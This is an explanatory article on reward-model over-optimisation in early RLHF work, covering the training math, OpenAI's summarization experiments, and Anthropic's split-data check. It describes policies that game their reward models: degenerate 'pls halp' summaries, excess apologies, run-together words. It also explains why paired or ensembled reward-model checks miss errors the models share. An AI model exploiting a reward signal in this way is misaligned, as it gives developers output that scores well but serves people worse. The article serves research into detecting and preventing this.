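# Reward-model over-optimisation in early RLHF papers, 2020–2022

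## How these models were trained and what over-optimisation means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model to give responses that people prefer. The model first learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it, but this alone does not make it good at answering questions or summarising letters. Developers can then train it to imitate good examples. However, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) points out that the training objective for imitation makes no distinction between an invented fact and a slightly different choice of synonym. In RLHF, people compare responses instead, a second network learns to predict which one they will pick, and developers train the language model to produce responses that the second network scores highly.

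Much of the early RLHF work on language models came from two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, between 2020 and 2022. Their papers reported large gains and also a recurring problem called over-optimisation. The reward model's score is only a prediction of human preference, and with enough training it can keep rising while people come to like the output less. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes RLHF as one of several training stages that now follow a model's initial training on text.

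### Collecting comparisons

RLHF starts from a model that can already do the task passably. This model is called the initial policy, because "policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model being trained. For the summarization paper, OpenAI trained the initial policy on human-written summaries of Reddit posts. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's first general instruction-following model, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained it on example answers that contractors wrote, using about 13,000 prompts.

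People then compare outputs. Stiennon and colleagues showed labellers a post with two summaries and asked which was better; the released dataset holds 64,832 such choices. To collect comparisons faster, Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt, since a ranking of nine replies yields 36 pairs. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic had crowdworkers converse with an assistant that offered two responses at every turn. Workers asking for help picked the more helpful response, while those trying to provoke bad behaviour picked the more harmful one, which the developers then counted as the worse of the two.

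A language model can also supply the comparisons. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness, but for harmlessness it asked a language model which of two responses better fitted a written principle. The rest of the procedure stayed the same.

### Fitting the reward model

The reward model is a network that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number. (Anthropic's papers call it a preference model; it is the same thing.) Developers usually build it from a language model by swapping the last layer, which predicts the next word, for one that produces the score. They then adjust it to reduce the pairwise loss, averaged over all the comparisons:

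$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the response the labeller preferred, *y_l* is the one the labeller rejected, and *r* is the score. If the two responses score the same, the loss is 0.69. If the preferred response is one point ahead, the loss falls to 0.31. If it is behind, the loss grows with the gap, from 1.31 at one point to 3.05 at three.

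The same function turns any two scores into a prediction about people:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two responses have the same score, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to pick either. If the scores differ by 1, it predicts that people will pick the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time, rising to 88% for a difference of 2 and 95% for a difference of 3. Adding ten to every score would change none of these predictions, so a reported reward of 2.5 can't be interpreted without knowing where zero is. Stiennon and colleagues set zero at the average score of the human-written summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues set it at the average score of their labellers' own answers. Anthropic also reports Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess, calculated from people's choices between models' responses. Differences in Elo predict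 preferences in the same way, but one point of reward equals about 174 Elo points.

Bai and colleagues checked whether their assistant's reward models were calibrated, so that a response given a 73% chance of being preferred was in fact preferred about 73% of the time. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on helpfulness and harmlessness together were slightly under-confident, meaning that their predictions were right a little more often than the score differences implied. The check used responses similar to those in the training data, so it does not show that the models are calibrated on other kinds of responses. Stiennon and colleagues gave reasons to expect reward models to be less reliable on responses unlike their training data, because the models have limited capacity and learn from a small number of comparisons over a fairly narrow range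 of responses.

### Training the policy against the score

The last step uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general-purpose reinforcement-learning algorithm. The policy writes a response to a prompt, and the reward model scores the finished response. PPO then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to make responses that scored better than expected more probable and those that scored worse less probable. This repeats over many thousands of prompts. No one needs to read the responses during this stage, so training can run for a long time at low cost, but the policy can also get worse without anyone noticing.

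PPO restrains each update, keeping the policy close to its own recent version. That does not stop many small updates from adding up to a large move. The OpenAI and Anthropic papers therefore describe a second restraint, tied to the initial policy, which they build into the reward itself. In the form that Stiennon and colleagues give:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

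Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the current policy gives response *y* to prompt *x*, π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability under the initial policy, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose training has made a response 150 times as probable as before. The natural logarithm of 150 is about 5, so the penalty lowers that response's score by about 5β. If the response's probability has not changed, the penalty is zero.

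Stiennon and colleagues used the KL penalty for two reasons. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores can be trusted to some extent. Ouyang and colleagues say they added the penalty to mitigate over-optimisation.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm in that penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from the initial policy:

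$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

To estimate the KL divergence, developers sample responses from the trained policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability before training, and average the logarithms of these ratios. They use samples because there are too many possible responses to sum over. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a divergence of 5 nats means that the trained policy's typical response is roughly 150 times as probable as it was before training.

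People in the field often say "KL distance", but Lambert notes that it is not a true distance. One reason is that the order matters. If one coin is fair and another lands heads 99% of the time, the divergence of the biased coin from the fair one is about 0.64 nats, while the divergence of the fair coin from the biased one is about 1.61 nats. The version in these papers averages over the trained policy's outputs, so it grows large when that policy often produces outputs that the initial policy almost never did.

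Best-of-N sampling gives a feel for the scale. Here nobody trains the policy at all. The initial policy writes N responses, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the top one. Choosing in this way still changes which responses come out, so the procedure as a whole amounts to a new policy with its own KL divergence from the initial one. The usual formula for it is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

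Each possible response has a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the initial policy's responses that score below it. The rank of a single random response is uniformly distributed. The rank of the best of N responses has density $N u^{N-1}$, which is concentrated near 1 and is also the ratio of new probability to old. The divergence is therefore the average of $\log N + (N-1)\log u$ over best-of-N responses. The average of $\log u$ over these responses is $-1/N$, so the divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$.

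| N | log N | (N − 1)/N | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.08 | 0.88 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.2 |
| 512 | 6.24 | 1.00 | 5.2 |

Once N, the number of samples per prompt, is large, each doubling adds only about 0.7 nats of KL divergence. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

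The early papers treated the formula as exact, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the same bound. Beirami and colleagues' counterexample is a model that can only answer 0 or 1, with equal probability, under a reward that favours 1. The best of 512 answers is almost always 1, which is twice as probable as before, so the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.2 nats because it doesn't account for nearly all the samples being repeats. Beirami and colleagues show that the error is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the likeliest response. For N = 512, this guarantees an error under 0.1 nats if no response has a probability above roughly one in five million. Yes-or-no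 answers won't meet that condition, but a summary of a few dozen words usually will, so the figures in the summarization paper are probably close to right.

Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers rated a PPO policy and a best-of-N policy about equally when the two had the same average reward, even though the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point. Gao and colleagues saw the same pattern and concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimisation across different methods. A policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, and those changes also increase its KL divergence. Five nats of KL divergence under PPO therefore represent a different amount of optimisation against the reward model than five nats under best-of-N.

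### Over-optimisation and two faults that resemble it

Experiments on over-optimisation use two quantities: the proxy reward, which is the score that training increases, and the gold reward, which represents true quality. The gold reward comes from human choices or, in some experiments, from a second model standing in for the human. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a higher proxy reward goes with a lower gold reward. It is an example of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

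In a hypothetical run, the policy scores 1, 2 and 3 points above the initial policy at three successive checkpoints. The reward model therefore predicts that people will prefer it to the initial policy 73%, 88% and 95% of the time, but they actually prefer it 65%, 70% and 55% of the time. The reward model overestimated this preference from the first checkpoint, but training was still helping up to the second. Over-optimisation began somewhere after that. People still prefer the last checkpoint to the initial policy, so a win over the initial policy does not show that training stopped in time.

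Readers often run this together with two other faults, and since the remedies differ it pays to keep them apart.

*Overfitting* concerns the reward model alone and can happen before any policy is trained. If a developer collects 300 comparisons of cooking advice in which, by chance, the replies that mention butter nearly always won, a large reward model can get almost all 300 right by favouring butter, yet do little better than guessing on the next 300. Testing it on new comparisons reveals the problem immediately. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, each reply appeared in as many as eight pairs, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Processing all the pairs from one prompt together fixed this.

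*Exploitation* requires a policy trained against the reward model. Suppose a reward model for customer-service letters learned from letters that contained one apology at most. The apology made those letters better, and the reward model predicts fresh comparisons of similar letters very well. PPO then trains the policy to write letters with an apology in every sentence. The training data contained nothing like these letters, and the reward model scores them very high, but customers find them absurd. This gap between the responses a reward model learned from and those the policy now produces is called distribution shift. Exploitation doesn't require intent, because PPO raises the probability of whatever scores well, whether or not the score is deserved. Gao and colleagues mention a real example from other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, where optimised policies wrote very long answers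 even when a short one would have been preferable. Exploitation is the usual cause of over-optimisation as defined above.

*Label mismatch* differs from the other cases because the reward model correctly predicts what the labellers prefer. For example, a clinic might want accurate answers to medical questions but hire labellers with no medical training, who have a minute for each pair and tend to pick the more confident reply. The reward model learns that preference, and the policy becomes confident. Fresh comparisons match the reward model's predictions, and the labellers like the trained policy as much as its score predicts, so only a doctor would notice any inaccurate answers.

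Labellers sometimes reward outputs that researchers don't want. Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project whose summaries pleased the labellers but seemed fairly poor to the researchers. In response, they trained labellers closely and kept checking that the two groups agreed. The Constitutional AI paper traces its predecessor's evasive replies to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasiveness when the input was harmful. Gao and colleagues count this mismatch as a further source of over-optimisation, which their own experiments could not capture. It fits the definition only if the intended judges are people other than the labellers.

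| Fault | Reward model on fresh comparisons from the same source | Labellers' view of the heavily trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting | Predicts them poorly | Worse than the score implies |
| Exploitation | Can predict them well | Worse than the score implies, and eventually falling |
| Label mismatch | Predicts them well | As good as the score implies, though the developers disagree |

A reward model can be both overfitted and exploited, and overfitting gives the policy more errors to exploit. The summarization paper and the helpful-and-harmless paper blur the distinction by using "overfitting" for what happens when a policy is optimised too far against its reward model, which is exploitation in the sense used here. Lambert's distinction seems the most useful. In overfitting, the same measure looks good on old data and bad on new data, whereas in over-optimisation the policy does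 improve on the measure, but the measure was never quite the right one.

### The five papers

- **2020, OpenAI.** Stiennon and colleagues measured how often labellers preferred a policy's summaries to human-written ones, at increasing strengths of optimisation against one reward model.
- **March 2022, OpenAI.** Ouyang and colleagues measured how often labellers preferred InstructGPT's replies to those of a baseline model, along with performance on public tests of truthfulness, toxicity and language skills.
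- **April 2022, Anthropic.** Bai and colleagues, in the helpful-and-harmless paper, measured the gap between the score a policy was trained on and the score from a second reward model fitted to separate comparisons. They also computed Elo scores from crowdworkers' choices.
- **October 2022, OpenAI.** Gao and colleagues measured gold reward against KL divergence, with a large reward model in place of human judges and smaller ones as proxies.
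- **December 2022, Anthropic.** Bai and colleagues, in *Constitutional AI*, measured helpfulness and harmlessness as Elo scores from crowdworkers' choices at successive points in training.

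## Checking the score against human judges: OpenAI's summarization experiment

The most direct check for over-optimisation is to train several policies against the reward model to different degrees, ask people which outputs they prefer, and compare their choices with the reward model's predictions. Stiennon and colleagues did this in 2020 with summaries of Reddit posts.

### Setting up the comparison

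Reddit users often end a long post with a one- or two-sentence summary headed "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read". Stiennon and colleagues used these as human-written reference summaries. Their filtered dataset has 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. They kept only posts whose reference summary was between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and they also limited the policies' summaries to 48 tokens. Without a limit, a policy could have beaten the human writers just by covering more of the post.

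Labellers judged how faithfully each summary would convey the post to someone who read only the summary. Before seeing the post, they wrote down their interpretation of each summary. This revealed ambiguities that readers tend to miss when they already know what the post says.

The reward model in this experiment, called rm3, had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). It was an earlier version than those used for the paper's main results, and was trained on about 47,000 comparisons. Only about 2,600 of these included a summary from a PPO policy, which had moved just 1.8 nats from its starting point. The most heavily optimised source in the data was a best-of-63 policy, at 3.2 nats.

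Stiennon and colleagues trained separate policies against rm3, varying the strength of the KL penalty (β). Values of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 gave policies with KL divergences from the initial policy of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats. The paper also includes summaries from a policy at 250 nats. A typical summary from that policy is roughly 10¹⁰⁸ times as probable as it was under the initial policy. The initial policy would practically never have written such text, and nothing in rm3's training data resembled it.

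Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written reference summaries of the same posts. The percentage of comparisons in which they preferred the policy's summary can be compared across policies because the references stay the same, and 50% means that labellers liked the policy's summaries as much as the references. The reward model's scores give a predicted percentage to compare with the real one. To check whether labellers' standards shifted during the project, Stiennon and colleagues included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the references in most batches, and the results stayed constant apart from noise.

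### Quality rose, then fell

Under light optimisation, labellers liked the summaries more than before. With stronger optimisation, their preference dropped below the reward model's prediction and then declined outright. Among the most heavily optimised policies, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preference.

This is much worse than a gap between predicted and actual preference, because a developer who picked among those late policies by score would have picked one of the worst.

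According to OpenAI's web article on the experiment, *learning to summarize with human feedback*, the best samples had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of reference summaries. Quality therefore peaked at scores that only about one human-written summary in a hundred reaches. A developer with a stock of human-written answers can find that level without collecting new labels. But this is a single experiment, and other reward models may fail well below or well above that level.

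The graph also doesn't cover the paper's best-known policies. OpenAI trained those against later reward models, which had learned from roughly 12,000 further comparisons involving summaries from policies trained against rm3. The final 1.3B policy was 18 nats from its starting point, and labellers preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. So 18 nats is not too far in itself, because the position of the peak depends on the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later fitted curves to estimate that position.

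### The summaries at 250 nats

The paper includes eight summaries from the policy at 250 nats. One, about a tenant whose fridge broke a month ago, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ends "pls halp". The other seven follow almost the same template, whatever the post was about.

| Repeated feature | Summaries containing it, out of eight |
|---|---|
| "negatively effecting" | 8 |
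| "???" in the middle of the text | 8 |
| "thoghtwise" or "thoght wise" | 8 |
| The insult "dumbass" | 8 |
| A closing "pls", usually with "help" or "halp" | 8 |
| "stubbornly" | 6 |
| "postponees" | 4 |

Stiennon and colleagues call these summaries long, low in quality and full of idiosyncrasies, but note that they still reflect the rough gist of each post. The fridge summary, for example, is about a landlord and a repair, so an automatic check that it is on topic would probably pass it.

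The details are less reliable. In one post, which OpenAI prints in full, a 28-year-old man who surfs and snowboards asks whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. A better policy's summary keeps the question but oddly adds "given I live in San Jose CA" as a reason it might be too late. The over-optimised summary drops the question and says he is putting the hobby off for "logistics reasons" and harming his progress "academically". Neither detail is in the post. The policy added them to fit the template, which includes an obstacle and some damage.

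### Testing the reward model with known faults

Stiennon and colleagues also tested their reward models without training a policy, using pairs of summaries in which they already knew which was better. For some pairs, labellers made small edits to improve existing summaries, and other labellers then chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which.

When the improvement made the summary longer, the 6.7B reward model preferred the edited version 89.2% of the time and people did so 88.6% of the time. When it made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred the edited version only 66.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% for people. These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 62.6% and 76.4% for the shortening edits, which also shows the reward model preferring them less often than people did.

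People were also less likely to choose an improvement that shortened the text, so part of the reward model's bias towards length accurately reflects theirs. The remaining ten points are its own error. Both pushed the policy towards longer summaries, and according to OpenAI, the policies converged on the longest the limit allowed. To see how much of the human preference came from length, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from which policies had written the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then set the lengths equal. This reduced the 6.7B policy's win rate over reference summaries from about 70% to about 65%, so most of the gain did not come from length.

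Other pairs set a sound summary against one with a deliberate fault.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B model prefers the better | 6.7B model prefers the better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | Same summary with the people's roles reversed | 93.1% | 97.4% |
| Title of the post | Title of a random post | 97.4% | 98.5% |
| Title of the post | Same title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
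| Reference summary | Three random sentences from the post | 69.5% | 59.5% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary with "What should I do?" added | 34.3% | 74.5% |

Both reward models were good at detecting fairly subtle differences in who did what to whom. But the 6.7B model scored a title pasted in twice above the same title on its own about 42% of the time. The smaller model did much better on that test, so the larger model was not better in every respect.

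The last row comes from the subreddit r/tifu, where people tell embarrassing stories and aren't asking for advice. A summary that ends with "What should I do?" is wrong there, but the 1.3B model scored the version with the question higher about two times in three. This is probably because most posts in the dataset are about relationships, where the writer usually wants advice and a good summary often ends by asking for it. The reward model seems to have learned to score requests for help highly in general.

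That result may explain "pls halp". If a reward model scores a summary higher for asking for help, even where no request belongs, PPO can push the policy to add a request to every summary and then to make it more insistent. This link is an inference that Stiennon and colleagues don't draw, and the 1.3B model in the table is probably the final version, not rm3. But the final version was trained on more data, including summaries from policies optimised against rm3, and still had the fault, so rm3 very likely had it too.

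*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a similar case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. During training, the policy learned to apologise persistently, and the run collapsed.

Tests like these take little effort, and a developer can run them before PPO starts, but someone has to think of the fault first. A researcher who had read a few hundred Reddit posts might well think of testing an unnecessary request for advice, but nobody would have thought of testing "thoghtwise". The tests can therefore reveal faults that PPO may exploit, but they can't show that a reward model has none.

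### How much human judges agree

The experiment uses human preference as its standard, but any single human choice is unreliable. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one set of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Agreement also depends on which summaries people are comparing. The figures below are for pairs of summaries from the same model.

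| Source of both summaries | Two labellers agree | 6.7B reward model agrees with a labeller |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3B supervised model | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| 6.7B supervised model | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B policy after PPO | 60.4% | 62.3% |

Guessing would give 50%, so agreement on the trained policy's summaries is only about half as far above chance as on the supervised models'. The trained policy generally writes better summaries, and two samples from it probably differ less in quality. The researchers had the same difficulty, agreeing with each other only about 65% of the time on the hardest pairs, which were also two samples from one trained policy.

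The middle and right-hand columns show that the reward model predicted a labeller's choice about as well as another labeller did, both before and after training. The drop from about 70% to 62% in the right-hand column is therefore not evidence that the policy had begun to exploit the reward model. The model's agreement with people is informative only when compared with their agreement with each other.

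Lower agreement also makes the human check more expensive. Suppose that each labeller independently picks the better summary with probability *p*. Two labellers then agree with probability *a*, where

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2a - 1 = (2p-1)^2$$

Mistaken choices pull the measured preference towards 50%, multiplying any real difference between two policies by 2*p* − 1. The number of comparisons needed to detect that difference grows as 1/(2*p* − 1)², which equals 1/(2*a* − 1). When agreement falls from 70.8% to 60.4%, 2*a* − 1 falls from 0.416 to 0.208, so the developer needs about twice as many comparisons. This figure is rough because the 60.4% has a standard error of nearly six percentage points.

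The problem is worst when a developer compares two late checkpoints directly, as deciding when to stop training often requires. Judges find it easier to compare each checkpoint's output with human-written text. In the evaluations behind the paper's main results, which compared each policy's summaries with reference summaries, labellers agreed 73% of the time. Even with reference summaries, it takes about 700 comparisons per policy to separate a win rate of 65% from one of 70% by two standard errors. A test with a hundred comparisons can't reliably detect a decline of a few points after the peak.

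Taking the majority choice of three labellers also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77%, on the part of the training data with enough overlap. Stiennon and colleagues still usually collected only one label per pair, because they wanted as many different comparisons as possible for training the reward model. The best balance between more pairs and more labels per pair may be different for an evaluation.

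### Best-of-N sampling and ROUGE

Best-of-N sampling optimises against a reward model without any training, whereas training the 6.7B policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to 320 specialised processors running for a day. Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to test how well different measures of quality pick out good summaries. For each post, they generated up to 2,048 summaries with the 1.3B supervised model, selected the one each measure scored highest, and had labellers compare it with the reference summary.

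They did this with three reward models and with ROUGE, a long-established automatic measure of summaries. ROUGE counts the words, or short sequences of words, that a summary shares with a human-written one. It is easy to compute, but it gives a low score to a good summary in different words and can give a high score to a poor one that uses the right vocabulary. Best-of-N can compare ROUGE and the reward models fairly, even though they use different units, because only the ranking of the samples matters.

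Choosing summaries by ROUGE improved quality at first, but quality peaked at a smaller N and a much lower level than with any of the reward models, and then seemed to deteriorate much faster. ROUGE agreed with labellers only about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models. On pairs from the trained 6.7B policy, it agreed with them about 50% of the time, no better than chance, while the 6.7B reward model agreed with them 62% of the time.

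Over-optimisation can therefore also happen with a fixed formula that nobody trained, and in this experiment it happened sooner than with the learned reward model. Whether a learned score is good enough depends on how hard the developer plans to optimise against it, as well as on how accurate it is on ordinary summaries.

Even with 2,048 samples, the standard formula gives best-of-N a KL divergence of only 6.6 nats, so the test can't reproduce anything like the text at 250 nats. However, PPO has to move further than best-of-N to reach the same average reward. Stiennon and colleagues don't list the policies they matched to find this, but they may be the three pairs optimised against rm3 that are compared directly in their labelled data.

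| Best-of-N policy | KL by the formula | PPO policy compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 1.2 nats | 3.8 nats |
| Best of 64 | 3.2 nats | 9.4 nats |
| Best of 512 | 5.2 nats | 19.0 nats |

If these are the matched pairs, PPO moved about three to four times as far to reach the same score. A developer should therefore note the average reward at which best-of-N goes wrong, and treat the same reward under PPO as the warning level.

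### Later experiments on the same data

OpenAI released the comparisons, and other researchers have used them to repeat parts of the experiment. The later studies described here used models as judges, which made them cheaper to run but less direct, because those models have their own biases.

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole procedure in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, using Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at about 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each size four times with different random seeds and used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to compare the resulting summaries with the reference summaries. Larger models did better, as in OpenAI's 2020 experiment, and GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9B model's summaries over the references nearly 80% of the time.

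Two of the 1B runs reached about 50 and 85 nats, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. The policy had begun running words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Yet these two runs scored higher than the others on the reward minus the KL penalty, which PPO was maximising, so someone following only the training curves would have judged them the most successful.

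All these runs used a KL coefficient of 0.05, the same as OpenAI's main runs, which had ended at 14 and 18 nats. The coefficient sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the initial policy, but how far the policy moves also depends on the reward model and, evidently, on chance. Developers therefore have to measure the divergence in every run.

The 1B reward model was an obvious possible cause of the two policies' failure. Huang and colleagues found that it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, compared with 73% for the 2.8B model and 77% for the 6.9B model. A rate below 50% is strange, because the same 1B model predicted the human labels correctly 63% of the time. Part of the disagreement may come from GPT-3.5, but the two policies clearly failed, because they wrote summaries without spaces.

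These summaries look nothing like the ones from 2020, although the posts, comparisons and training method were largely the same. Each policy learned to exploit the faults of its own reward model, so a filter designed to catch one over-optimised policy's bad summaries will probably miss another's.

Subtler changes can matter too. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained summarization policies at Google on the same comparisons. Reinforcement learning roughly doubled the length of the summaries, although the summaries people had preferred were only slightly longer than those they had rejected. The policy had exaggerated a mild human preference. The amount of text the summaries shared with the post also doubled. Eisenstein and colleagues treat this as a second exaggerated preference, for copying, but the evidence for it is weaker because longer summaries would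 share more text with the post anyway.

Eisenstein and colleagues also compared two simulated judges. One was a large reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the smaller models used in training, and the other was PaLM 2, a general-purpose Google model that had not been trained on them. Over-optimisation was more visible with PaLM 2, whose preference for the trained policy fell as KL divergence grew. They concluded that a judge trained on the same data as the reward model can overestimate the policy's quality. The two are likely to share some mistakes, so both give higher scores to a policy that exploits them.

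Over-optimisation also occurs without PPO or a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly from the comparisons, raising the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested DPO and several variants on the Reddit posts, using a reward model instead of a human judge to score the summaries. When the constraint on moving away from the initial policy was weak, most of the existing methods reached their best quality 30% to 40% of the way through a single pass over the training data. After that, their summaries got worse while KL divergence kept growing.

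## Checking with a second reward model: Anthropic's split-data experiment

Human judges have to label new comparisons for every checkpoint, which is slow and expensive. In 2022, Bai and colleagues tried a cheaper check on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless assistant, using only comparisons they already had:

1. Split the comparisons into two halves.
2. Train one reward model on each half.
3. Train the policy against one of them, called the training reward model here.
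4. During the run, also score the policy's responses with the other, the test reward model.

The training reward model will learn some patterns that are in its half of the data only by chance. PPO pushes the policy towards responses that score well because of those patterns, but the test reward model learned from different comparisons and probably lacks them. If the training reward model's score keeps climbing and the test reward model's score doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the training reward model.

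### The experiment

Bai and colleagues had about 140,000 comparisons, roughly 96,000 on helpfulness and 44,000 on harmlessness, and trained each reward model on about 70,000 of them. They used seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each about four times as large as the one before. In one version, they trained policies of all seven sizes against a 52B reward model. In the other, they trained each policy against a reward model of its own size. They then scored every policy with test reward models of all seven sizes, which gave 49 combinations per version.

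The KL penalty was very weak, with a coefficient of 0.001, so a policy 100 nats from its starting point lost only 0.1 points of reward. But responses were limited to 32 tokens, compared with 128 in the paper's other experiments, so the policies couldn't raise their scores by writing at length, as OpenAI's summarization policies had tended to do. The reward models might have looked less robust with longer responses.

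The two scores also need a common zero to be comparable, so Bai and colleagues subtracted each reward model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. This doesn't correct for differences in scale, and they found that the same training raised scores more on larger test reward models. Scores from a 52B training reward model and a 13M test reward model could therefore diverge without any exploitation. A developer who repeats the check should use two reward models of the same size.

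### Agreement up to about 150,000 samples

For every policy size, the two reward models' scores agreed closely early in training and then diverged, with the test reward model giving the lower score. In the main example, training was quite robust up to about 150,000 samples.

Bai and colleagues took the divergence as a sign that the policy had over-optimised. A gap alone doesn't show over-optimisation as defined here, because quality may still be improving. Suppose the training score at three checkpoints is 2.0, 2.6 and 3.0, while the test score is 1.9, 2.2 and 2.3. The gap grows from 0.1 to 0.7, but the last checkpoint still has the highest test score. If the test score is accurate, a developer who stopped training when the gap opened would miss some real improvement. A test score that levels off or falls is a stronger warning.

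The researchers also concluded that larger reward models are more robust, partly because the larger test reward models distinguished better between policies. That shows sensitivity more than resistance to exploitation. Comparing the two versions of the experiment gives better evidence. Policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on a 52B reward model, while policies of the same sizes trained against a 52B reward model did better. However, those scores came from another 52B reward model, and the smallest policies wrote text unlike the 52B models' responses that made up nearly all the reward models' training data. Some of these runs also became unstable and ended early.

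Splitting the data makes each reward model slightly worse. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula for accuracy on helpfulness comparisons, which implies that halving the data lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. A developer could run the check on two halves and then train a final reward model on all the data, though the check would not strictly apply to that final model.

### Errors that both reward models share

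Bai and colleagues concede that the experiment is not conclusive, because both reward models may fail in the same way. This can be badly misleading. Suppose, for example, that both reward models overrate answers written as numbered lists, and that PPO makes the policy write more and more lists. Each score is then the sum of the true quality, the error both reward models share, and an error specific to that model. For simplicity, suppose the test reward model has only the shared error.

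| Checkpoint | True quality | Shared error | Training model's own error | Training score | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Late | −0.4 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The two reward models' scores never differ by more than 0.2 points, and both rise throughout, so the run passes the check. At the late checkpoint, the test reward model predicts that people will prefer the policy to the initial policy 90% of the time, but they prefer it only 40% of the time, so training has made it worse. The check doesn't detect this because subtracting one score from the other removes the error both models share, along with the true quality, and leaves only the 0.2 points specific to the training reward model.

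More reward models of the same kind would not help. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, however many judges there are. If a response's true quality were higher by some amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. The late checkpoint would still score 2.4 and 2.2 if its true quality were 2.2 and the shared error were zero. Distinguishing true quality from shared error requires outside evidence, such as human ratings, or an assumption about how the judges fail.

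Outside evidence also contains errors. If a developer estimates each reward model's error by subtracting one person's rating, that person's mistakes enter every estimate and look exactly like an error the models share. Afrin and Shihab suggest measuring the errors against two outside sources whose mistakes are independent, then calculating the covariance between the two sets of measurements. The sources' mistakes cancel on average, leaving the reward models' own errors. This works best with different kinds of sources, such as an exact test of correctness and a separate judge.

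Both reward models in Anthropic's experiment came from language models with the same pretraining data, the large body of text that a model learns from before any human comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues argued that this limits how much the two can differ, so they are likely to share errors and the experiment may understate over-optimisation.

To test the effect of pretraining, the researchers pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each language model. The 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate on ordinary helpfulness comparisons, with a standard deviation below one percentage point. They differed much more on responses that one of them had scored highest among several. Reward models from other pretraining runs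 gave those responses significantly lower scores than reward models from the same run did, and this gap did not disappear at larger sizes. Given the same 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs scored different ones highest more than half the time.

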